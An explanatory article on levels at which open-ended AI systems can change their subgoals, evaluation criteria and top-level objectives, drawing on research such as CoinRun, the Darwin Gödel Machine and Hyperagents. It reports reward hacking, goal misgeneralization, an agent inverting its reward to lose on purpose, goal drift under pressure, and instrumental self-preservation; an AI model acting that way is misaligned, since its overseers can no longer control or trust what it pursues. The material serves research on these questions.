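# Levels at which an open-ended AI system can change its own objectives

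## What is an objective in an AI system, and what is open-endedness?

An open-ended AI system is a program, or a group of programs working together, that keeps producing things its observers have not seen before and can learn from, such as algorithms, proofs, game strategies or molecules. Researchers call these products artifacts. Most AI systems work toward a target that their designers set in advance, such as a high score on a fixed test. An open-ended system may do that too, but it may also set itself new targets, change the tests by which it judges its results, or, at the extreme, rewrite the goal behind those tests. Researchers disagree about how much of this an open-ended system needs and how much people can safely allow.

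### Where an objective can sit

An objective determines which outcomes count as better, for a system or for the process that produces it. In machine learning, the system and the process can have different objectives, because developers write a scoring rule instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until the score is high. The scoring rule is one objective. The trained system may also contain a goal, either because someone wrote one into its instructions or because training produced one in its weights. Finally, an observer can infer a goal that would explain the system's behaviour.

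*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) names these objectives. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select one system over another. The mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below") is the criterion that a trained system itself uses to choose between possible outputs. The behavioural objective is the goal that the system's behaviour appears to serve. According to the paper, many systems have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. Image classifiers generally have no mesa-objective either. Training reduced their error rates, but they do not run through a set of options and score each one. An observer can still assign a bottle cap the behavioural objective of behaving exactly as it does,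 but this adds no information about the cap.

An agent's behavioural objective can differ from the base objective it was trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The base objective was to get the coin, and the behavioural objective was something like "move right". Both objectives had earned the same score during training, so watching the agents on those levels could not have distinguished them.

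When the experimenters placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. The reward rule had not changed, so what the agents pursued depended on both the rule and the levels they trained on.

Inferring a goal from behaviour is a statistical judgement, and Langosco and colleagues write it as one. They take a record $\tau$ of what the system did and compare two explanations. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$; the other is that it is a "device", a mechanism that runs through its moves without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the record a probability, averaged over the candidate reward functions or the candidate devices. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns a low reward in the new setting and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, which is to say that it fails while still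 looking purposeful. The most plausible goals then follow from

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

The last factor is the observer's prior, the weight that the observer gave each goal before seeing any behaviour. Two observers with different priors can watch the same agent and infer different goals.

It is harder to establish what the CoinRun agent has learned internally. Langosco and colleagues found that its actor, the part of the network that picks moves, had learned a direction as a stand-in for the coin, while its critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned a location. Calling either stand-in "the agent's goal" is a simplification. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) proposes a broad test, by which a system plans toward an internal goal if it consistently chooses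 its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The agent PlaNet comes close by design, since it refines its plans using one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that predicts the reward. Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how much a single network without such separate parts plans in this way.

Written goals are much easier to inspect. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for improving computer programs, prints the instructions given to the system's language model. They tell the model to improve a Python program against a formal evaluator, and they name the metric to increase. Anyone can read and edit that goal, but finding out whether the model pursues it requires examining the model's weights and behaviour.

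The designers' intention is in none of these places. Ngo and colleagues describe a robot claw that people trained to grasp a ball by rewarding attempts that looked successful on camera. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The reward did not match what the designers wanted, and researchers call exploiting such a mismatch reward hacking. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the agent still learned something else.

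### Ends and means

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues because reaching it helps with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to fill out, but people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they do want. Similarly, an artificial agent might place no value on its own survival and still act to preserve itself, because it can do more for its goal if it keeps running. From here on, "subgoal" means an instrumental goal that a system adopts because reaching it should serve an objective it already has. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but he treats changes to final goals very differently.

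The distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply to a trained system. Langosco and colleagues built a second game, a maze with keys and chests, in which opening a chest used up one key and only opened chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward. Their behaviour in the maze is consistent with wanting keys for their own sake, but also with wanting chests and wrongly "expecting" every key to help.

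### Open-endedness

The term "open-endedness" became prominent in the study of biological evolution and of artificial life, the field that simulates living systems in software. For a long time, its definitions were mostly informal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues proposed a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Under their definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when the successive artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer.

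To make this exact they imagine a system that produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer has a statistical model with which to predict any later one. The expected loss $L(t,T)$ measures how badly an observer who has seen $t$ artifacts predicts artifact number $T$, averaged over chance in what the system produces. The system shows novelty if

$$\text{for all } t \text{ and all } T>t \text{ there is some } T'>T \text{ such that } L(t,T') > L(t,T).$$

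In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact. Somewhere beyond it there is another that the frozen observer would predict even worse. Not every artifact has to be stranger than the one before, so long as a stranger one always comes eventually. The system is learnable if

$$L(t',T) < L(t,T) \quad \text{whenever } t<t'<T.$$

This time the artifact stays the same, and the observer must predict it better after seeing more of the history. This must hold for every artifact and every extension of the history.

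A toy case satisfies both conditions. Suppose an observer who has seen $t$ artifacts has an expected loss of $1 - t/T$ on the $T$-th. After 10 artifacts, the loss is 0.5 on the 20th and 0.75 on the 40th, so the later one is harder to predict. After 20 artifacts, the loss on the 40th drops to 0.5. This pattern continues forever, but the loss never exceeds 1. The definition therefore requires surprise to keep increasing, but not to increase without limit.

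Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why they require both novelty and learnability. If the set displays uniform random noise, a viewer can learn the distribution of the noise and then has nothing left to discover, because the screen remains unpredictable in detail but never becomes more so. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, each switch may bring novelty, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Their positive example is a student reading a research laboratory's papers. If the student knows Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations will be hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but the earlier papers will help with the later ones.

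Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, whose choice of loss expresses what it finds interesting (the student ignores the font and studies the method). Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without knowledge of the system, since otherwise it could discard the artifacts and take an interest in its own inventions instead. Different observers can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing novel in a Go program's progress, and an average player would at some point stop learning from it. Verdicts can also change over time. AdA, an agent trained on some 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world, keeps surprising human observers for about a month of training, and then the novelty starts to level off.

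*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a rigorous definition of open-endedness. The learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition is also demanding, since a single artifact that more history makes harder to predict violates it. They suggest a softer version that allows such failures with some small probability. They defend the reliance on an observer by arguing that open-endedness becomes measurable once the observer is chosen, because one can test how well people predict what the system will do next.

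Neither formula has a term for the system's own goals. The closest thing to an objective in them is the observer's loss. Hughes and colleagues' leading example of an open-ended system, although a narrow one, is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. It kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that they could learn from, yet its training rewarded winning throughout. Conversely, a system that swapped its goals at random could fail the definition, as the constantly switched television does.

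*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition, restates both inequalities, and adds that open-ended systems do not optimize a fixed objective. That may be true of many such systems, but it is a claim beyond the definition, and whether endless novelty requires changing goals needs a separate argument.

### The search loop

A language model on its own does not pass Hughes and colleagues' test for open-endedness. It learned from a fixed body of data, and an observer who could model that data would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. They suggest that such a model might recombine ideas without end if it had some external measure of which combinations are valid. Many systems for automated discovery take this approach. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes,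 Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which pairs a language model, which often produces plausible but false statements, with an evaluator that checks its output. FunSearch surpassed the best known results on some established problems.

The procedure is a loop. A person starts it: in AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind, the user supplies instructions, a first piece of code and the evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). From then on the system keeps an archive, a store of earlier programs. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) puts the cycle into notation. At step $t$ the archive $\mathcal{A}_t$ holds each program $x_i$ with its score $y_i$ and a list of its features $b_i$. A selection rule draws a few programs from the archive as parents, $S_t$. The language model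 reads the parents along with a prompt $P_t$ that contains the task description, and writes a new program, the child:

$$x_{t+1} \sim q_{\mathcal{L}}(\cdot \mid P_t, S_t).$$

The evaluator $E$ runs the child on the task $C$ and returns a score, $y_{t+1} = E(x_{t+1}; C)$. The system updates the archive with the result, and the selection rule draws again.

Many systems deliberately keep some variety in the archive, not just the highest scorers, because a poor result can be a stepping stone to a good one. *AgenticEvolve* sorts programs into a grid by their features, with ten divisions along each feature, and keeps the best program in every cell. An odd program with a middling score therefore survives if no better program shares its cell. Hughes and colleagues cite POET, a system that evolves simulated obstacle courses together with agents to run them, and periodically moves an agent from one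 course to another. Its agents eventually managed courses that direct training on them could not teach.

Despite the design's popularity, it is unclear how much the choice of parents contributes. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) tested this on discovering scientific equations and found that a loop that builds on earlier programs did no better than asking the model for fresh proposals with the same budget. The useful product of the loop there was a stock of candidate terms, from which a separate procedure could choose a good set. The result may not hold for other kinds of problems.

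This loop has objectives in more than one place. The evaluator and the selection rule determine which programs survive, and the prompt states what the language model should aim for. People usually write all three before the run, and nothing in the loop keeps them consistent. If someone changed the evaluator but not the prompt, the prompt would still direct the model toward the old measure while the archive filled with programs that did well on the new one.

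Recent systems let the AI control some of these parts. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a loop in which the artifacts are coding agents that rewrite their own code, though the agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent also controls the search, deciding during the run which candidates to revisit and which directions to abandon, but it still searches for programs with a high score.

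## What are the three levels at which a system's objectives can change?

An AI system that controls parts of its own search can change its objectives at three levels. It can replace its subgoals at time $t$, written $G_t$, with new subgoals $G_{t+1}$. This may be routine, such as setting a new target for the week's experiments. It can also replace its evaluation criteria $E_t$, the scores, tests, rubrics or judges that rank results, with new criteria $E_{t+1}$. Finally, it can replace its top-level objective $U$ with some other objective $U'$. $U$ is the standard by which the system accepts or rejects changes to its other aims, with no higher standard inside the system, so replacing it would alter the reason for running experiments at all. This three-level division is an analytical tool, not an established standard, and other researchers sort changes of goal differently.

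### One system, three changes

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory runs a system that designs battery materials. A language model proposes compounds, a simulator predicts their properties, and an archive stores the promising ones. The top-level objective, given in the instructions, is to find materials that make better car batteries. The only criterion at the start, $E_0$, scores materials by the energy they store per kilogram. The first subgoal, $G_0$, is to try variants of lithium iron phosphate, a common battery compound.

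After a few weeks the variants stop improving, and the system moves on to a family of sodium compounds. Only its subgoal has changed, since the energy score ranks sodium compounds the same way it ranked lithium ones.

Then the system finds that several of its best candidates feed fires when they overheat, and it adds a score for fire safety. This goes further, because it changes the ranking of results already in the archive. Suppose compound A scores 0.9 for energy and 0.2 for safety, while compound B scores 0.7 and 0.8. A led under the old criterion, but if the new criterion is the average of the two scores, B leads with 0.75 to A's 0.55.

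Finally, the system replaces $U$. It stops working on batteries and collects compounds that nobody has made before, for their novelty. A compound that could never work in a battery now counts as a success.

### A test for placing a change

The level of a change depends on which existing standard justifies it. A change is below the top level if a standard above it stays fixed, and at the top level if it replaces the last such standard. When the system turned to sodium, the energy score and $U$ both stayed in force. The energy score could not have justified adopting the fire-safety score, which ranks the compound that stores the most energy lower, but $U$ could, because a battery that catches fire is worse for a car. Neither standard justifies collecting useless compounds.

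The content of a change does not determine its level, since a pursuit of novelty can enter at any of the three. The system might adopt a subgoal of making fifty unfamiliar compounds this month because familiar ones have stopped yielding improvements. It might change its criterion by adding a novelty bonus to its score, because unfamiliar compounds have tended to lead to better batteries. The top-level objective has changed only if the system would keep pursuing novelty after learning that it does nothing for batteries. An experimenter could test this by giving the system good evidence that the bonus produces worse batteries and watching whether it drops the bonus. The result would be evidence but not proof, because a system that keeps the bonus may have reasoned badly about how to serve $U$.

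The level of a change also depends on how broadly $U$ is written. If the instructions had said "advance chemistry", the turn away from batteries could have met that standard, and it would then have been a change of subgoal. When the top-level objective is very broad, almost any change happens below it, so the assurance that "the top never changed" is worth little.

Many systems contain no standard above the score. In a typical program-search loop, the user-supplied evaluator is the highest standard in the running system, so $E_t$ and $U$ are the same. If such a system could rewrite its evaluator, even a sensible edit like the fire-safety score would replace its highest standard. The engineers might well approve of the edit, but their approval would come from outside the system.

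### Terminal and meta-level objectives

The phrase "top-level objective" can mean either a system's terminal goal or its meta-level objective, which is the rule by which it chooses goals and criteria. The two can differ, but in the battery system one sentence states both, since the system pursues better car batteries and also uses that goal to decide whether to accept a new score.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, keeps them in separate places. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its utility function $u$ expresses what it pursues, typically the total reward $r$ that it can expect from now until the end of its lifetime $T$:

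$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

A Gödel machine's target theorem is the statement it must prove before it rewrites its code, roughly that making the rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber lets the machine change both this theorem and its utility function $u$, provided it first proves, by the old versions, that the new ones are better. A machine could therefore adopt a less demanding target theorem and keep $u$. It would accept changes by a new rule but still pursue the same reward, so the change would be below the top level. Replacing $u$ would be a top-level change even if the machine had used the old $u$ to approve it.

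Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, separates them the other way round, with a constant rule and moving ends. The system has base goals $B_t$, which it pursues most of the time, and a metagoal, which limits how fast the base goals may change. Given some measure $d$ of the distance between two sets of goals, the metagoal is to ensure that

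$$d(B_{t+N}, B_t) < c \cdot d(B_t, B_{t-N}), \qquad c < 1.$$

Each change must be at most $c$ times the size of the one before. If the first change has size 1 and $c$ is one half, all the changes together come to at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. The metagoal doesn't specify which goals are good. Goertzel adds that chance events in the environment will keep disturbing the goals, so in practice the changes would settle at a small steady size instead of shrinking to zero. Because these small changes never stop, they can add up to move the system any distance from where it began.

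The placing test depends on the system's highest standard, which is $u$ in the Gödel machine and the metagoal in Goertzel's design. Such a system as Goertzel's could therefore count as unchanged at the top level even if its terminal goals had drifted from the original ones. Goertzel also sketches versions in which the metagoal, and then the distance measure too, may change in progressively smaller steps. Revising the metagoal is a top-level change even when it happens gradually.

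### Hard cases

**Judges with and without an anchor.** Suppose a learned model, the judge, scores the fire safety of each compound, and the system may replace the judge with a better one. The laboratory has recorded the results of burning 500 test cells. If the system accepts a new judge only when it predicts those results better than the old one, the records are an anchor, a fixed body of ground truth, and replacing the judge is a change of criterion. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an anchor of this kind.

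Without an anchor, the current judge has to select its successor. Suppose each new judge reverses a random 5% of its predecessor's yes-or-no verdicts, a change that looks harmless at each handover. After twenty handovers, the latest judge agrees with the original on only about 56% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The instructions may still mention better batteries, but if nothing in the system compares the judges with those instructions, the current judge sets the top-level objective, which changes with each handover. An anchor prevents this only for the cases it covers, so an anchor of 500 burned lithium cells may provide little information about sodium cells.

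A system can also have a fixed objective that it does not fully know. Suppose the engineers want the batteries that buyers want, and the system has yet to find out whether buyers care more about range or price. What it pursues will change as it learns, even though $U$ stays the same. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies when learning an objective turns into choosing it. In the paper's example, a child who is undecided between banking and medicine will ask one parent and adopt whatever career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

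If the parents agree with each other, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Writing $R$ for the goal, $h$ for the history of questions and answers, and $\mu$ for the state of the world, it satisfies

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

so the child's actions affect its beliefs about the goal only by providing evidence about the world. If instead the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent, and a child who wants the most reward asks the mother. This process is riggable, because the agent's behaviour shifts the goal it can expect to end up with.

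In an intermediate case, all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Each parent then gives each answer half the time, so the child cannot steer the result on average. But when the parents disagree, the career still depends on which parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this kind of influence can be harmful. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent receives a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can invert the reward so that losing is rewarded instead. Each reward function still comes up half the time, so the process is not riggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to invert the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. By doing so, the agent reverses its terminal goal, even though the rule "adopt the goal that the toss assigns" never changes.

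The most dramatic self-modifications may leave the objective unchanged. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let programs rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves but kept the tests fixed. The Gödel machine could likewise shift computing time between acting and searching for proofs without changing its utility function $u$. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalizes the distinction with two models. In the first, each action also selects the agent's next policy $\pi_{t+1}$, its way of choosing actions, while the utility function stays the same. In the second, each action selects the next utility function $u_{t+1}$, and the policy changes as a result.

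The line between changing a method and changing a criterion is less clear in a search loop, because the method usually includes the selection rule, which ranks results. A system that edits this rule to favour unfamiliar compounds has changed a criterion, even if its engineers class the rule as part of the method.

**Drift.** Sometimes nobody approves a change at all. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told language-model agents to maximize the profit of a simulated stock portfolio while messages and news pressed them toward low-emission companies. They measured drift at each step by where the money $M$ was:

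$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{M_{\text{profit}} - M_{\text{emissions}}}{M_{\text{total}}}.$$

An agent with all its money in the profitable stocks scores 0, and one with all of it in the low-emission stocks scores 1. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0 for thirty steps. The experimenters then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had been steady on their own, kept moving in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.

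The written objective never changed, and no standard approved a different one, so the placing test does not apply. Drift can still produce results that resemble a change at one of the three levels. In another experiment, the instructions made cutting emissions a temporary means, after which the agent was to return to profit. Several newer models that took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission shares already in the portfolio, even though the subgoal no longer served its purpose. Menon and colleagues warn that agents prone to drift may mistake an instrumental goal for their main one, which would in effect make a member of $G_t$ the top objective without any decision to do so.

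Who changed an objective can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose the battery system works like the one in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, whose agents can edit themselves but not how parents are selected. Also suppose a random edit makes one agent's instructions rank unfamiliar compounds above good batteries. Its odd compounds turn out to store a lot of energy, so the loop produces many descendants from it. The loop's objective hasn't changed, since this agent is just another variant that does well under the same score. But the line of agents now has a different top-level objective from its ancestors, although no agent ever weighed one objective against the other.

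If an engineer adds the fire-safety score by hand, the system has new criteria but did not revise them itself, and the standard used to approve the revision is the engineer's. Before assigning a level, one therefore has to specify whether "the system" means the agent alone, the agent and its search loop, or the agent, its search loop, and the people who maintain them.

### Other ways to sort changes of goal

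*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes four kinds of goal change, sorted by mechanism and by whether the agent intended them. Motivation drift is a change in the preferences themselves, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. Representation drift changes a concept that a preference relies on, but not the preference itself. Someone who values pets may decide that cows count as pets and begin to protect them. The other two kinds are deliberate attempts by the agent to make its goals easier to satisfy. Motivation hacking means editing one's own reward system, which for an AI would resemble taking a euphoric drug with no side effects. Representation hacking means editing one's picture of the world. An agent that values rabbits might simulate them, because real rabbits need food and space.

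The $U$, $E_t$, $G_t$ scheme does not fully account for representation drift. Suppose the battery system learns more electrochemistry and starts to count supercapacitors, which store charge on the surfaces of their electrodes, as batteries. $U$ now covers different things even though its wording is unchanged, so an observer looking for a replaced standard won't find one. Herd and colleagues take a similar example from earlier work, an agent built to maximize diamonds. It defines a diamond by the arrangement of carbon atoms, and may misapply that definition once it learns about quarks.

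They also argue that the remedies interfere with each other. Hard-wiring an agent's goals prevents motivation drift, but it leaves the agent with a rigid definition while its concepts change. People have some protection from this problem because their subgoals acquire value of their own. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor and find other reasons to do it. The old $U$ is gone, but one of its subgoals remains. But an agent with that flexibility can also pick up goals that nobody wanted, and it is more open to hacking, since it may learn to value new sources of reward in general.

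An agent that judged every plan by its present goals would refuse the euphoric drug, because taking it would leave those goals unmet. Herd and colleagues accept this reasoning in the abstract but are not fully convinced. They doubt that the protection is practical, because the agent would have to predict the outcome of every action, and perhaps every line of thought, which takes far more computation than relying on learned associations with reward. Their case rests on conceptual argument and analogies with people, and they tested none of it on AI systems.

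Layered goal stacks divide the goals more finely. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes five layers: an immutable safety constitution, the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, an improvement objective drawn from experience, and the current task. Lower layers may narrow higher ones but not override them. The stack in effect splits $U$ and $G_t$ into several parts. It has no layer for the evaluation criteria $E_t$ because the agent cannot change its evaluator. Yang presents the stack as a design and reports no implementation.

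*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades how far a system directs itself, from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions that include goal formation. In the general definitions of the grades, a system at 4 sets its own subgoals, and a system at 5 sets and revises its own goals without outside support. The scale has no step between them for a system that revises its criteria under a constant objective, such as the judge with an anchor. None of the six systems compared earned a 5 on any dimension, though Presgraves was the only rater and had developed one of the six.

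Classifications of self-improvement often leave out objectives. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) divides self-modifications by the part that changes, such as the learning rule, what the agent can represent, or its architecture. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts three levels from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a system alters its code without necessarily getting better, gets better within a fixed framework, or gets better at improving itself. A system working on car batteries could reach the third level without changing $U$ or $E_t$. It could also switch its objective from car batteries to novelty by editing one line of its instructions, without becoming more capable.

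## How much can a system invent by adding subgoals under fixed criteria?

A system that can change only its subgoals never revises its standard for a good result, but it may still find new things to try for a long time. It repeatedly generates a candidate task, discards it if it looks too easy, too hard or too dull, and otherwise attempts it and stores the result. Later tasks start from the stored results. Suppose the battery system, still judging everything by energy per kilogram, finds a sodium compound that scores well but cracks when it charges. Preventing the cracks becomes a new task, which the system could not have set before it had the compound. If a coating stops the cracks, the coating leads to further tasks.

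### Generating and filtering tasks

POET (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them. It could change the kinds of obstacle and their difficulty, but every course remained a two-dimensional track for a two-legged walker, and success still meant solving the course. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the aim as an ever-expanding tree of challenges and solutions, but adds that the original system still struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

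Such a tree can also grow in useless directions. A common filter is learning progress, which favours tasks on which the agent is improving, but an agent can keep improving at endless variations of a task that nobody cares about. *OMNI* (2023) adds a filter for interest. A language model is given the tasks the agent already does well, along with a few examples of interesting choices, and predicts which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The system then multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 1,000 trivial variants and 10 interesting tasks all showed the same learning progress, the system would pick an interesting task about 1% of the time using progress alone and about 91% of the time with the second filter.

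The language model rates tasks differently as the agent improves, because a task the agent has mastered is no longer interesting, but the standard for what is interesting stays fixed. That standard comes from the model's representation of human interests and the examples in its prompt. If the representation omits some kind of task, the agent will rarely practise it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

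The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine work on a fixed set of programming problems, but they invent their own projects for improving themselves. The run starts with one agent, a frozen language model (its weights don't change) with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive of agents. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one feature that might help, and gets this proposal back as a programming task. It then writes the feature into its own code, producing a child agent. The child takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

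Each proposal is a subgoal because the parent adopts it to raise a score it did not choose. One project replaced viewing and overwriting whole files with viewing them by line and replacing specific strings. In another, the agent made several attempts at a problem and had a language model pick the best.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that 80 rounds raised the share of solved problems from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents rewrote themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the gains is more informative than the final scores.

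The agents might have fitted their new features to these particular problems. The handwritten prompt that generates the proposals even includes SWE-bench's private tests, which agents don't see while solving the problems. But transfer experiments suggest that much of the gain was general. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. When the experimenters replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

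The archive mattered because progress was not steady. At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, a child agent scored below its parent, but the system kept exploring that line and eventually reached an agent better than all its predecessors. In a comparison run without an archive, each agent built on the latest working version, so a bad edit made later improvement harder. In another comparison run, the original agent did all the editing and never got better at it, and the early gains soon tapered off.

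### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine is limited in what it can improve because the step that turns logs into a proposal is handwritten and the agents cannot edit it. This does little harm in programming, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at rewriting itself, but an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers does not get better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore put two agents into one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own part of it. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

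| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main experiments | Hyperagents, selection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and workflow for the task | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Tasks, evaluator and language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

A hyperagent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it proposes changes, but in the main experiments it cannot change how the evaluator scores it or how the system chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They argue that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware, and that theirs leaves more of the system open to change than earlier ones did.

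The rule for choosing parents balances an agent's score against the attention it has already received. Agent $i$, with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive. The chance of selection is proportional to the weight. Suppose the three best agents in a larger archive have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and have 4, 1 and 0 children. Their weights are about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.27, so the weakest of the three is the most likely to become a parent, and the best is the least likely. An agent that scored zero and had no children would still have a small weight, about 0.007. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it only counts children. The rule sends the search back to neglected agents whether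 or not they are unusual.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians on test problems that the agents had not seen. In one run of 100 rounds, the hyperagents worked on two tasks at once. The first was to read machine-learning papers and predict whether conferences had accepted them. The hyperagents' score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.750), while the reviewing agent from the earlier AI Scientist-v2 system scored 0.630. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the initial agent failed only by using the wrong answer format. Later in one run, a hyperagent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent with no skill would score about 0.5 if it used the right format.

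The second job was to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward had to make the robot walk forward. In the test, the agents had to write a new reward that would make it raise its torso as high as possible. The agents' outputs in this job are themselves objectives, since the hyperagent sets a goal for a separate learning system and a fixed measure determines whether that goal was good. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436), while the default reward, which optimized the measure directly, scored 0.348. The hyperagents' rewards almost always taught the robot to jump, whereas those from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized for the task often only made it stand tall. That customized version scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task. The hyperagents scored higher on both, but neither difference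 was statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the main ingredients one at a time. When the original meta agent did all the editing, the system scored 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robot rewards. When each new agent replaced its predecessor and the system kept no archive, it scored 0.0 and 0.116. The full system did significantly better in all four comparisons. Paper review consists of yes-or-no decisions, so guessing would score far above 0.0, and the typical run in these tests presumably never learned to answer in the required format. An agent that failed a short preliminary test on either job received no further evaluation on the other. The results are good evidence that both ingredients helped the system get started, but weaker evidence about how much they add to an agent that already works.

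**Transfer to mathematics.** Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hyperagents had learned a general skill of improvement by moving them to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent that had evolved on papers and robots and gave it 50 rounds to produce a grader. The share of grades that matched those of human experts rose from 0.0 to 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630). The original meta agent stayed at a median of 0.0 with the same budget. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so the useful part was the procedure for making changes.

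The advantage was mostly speed. In a longer, 200-round experiment in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and the transferred ones reached 0.640, a difference that was not significant.

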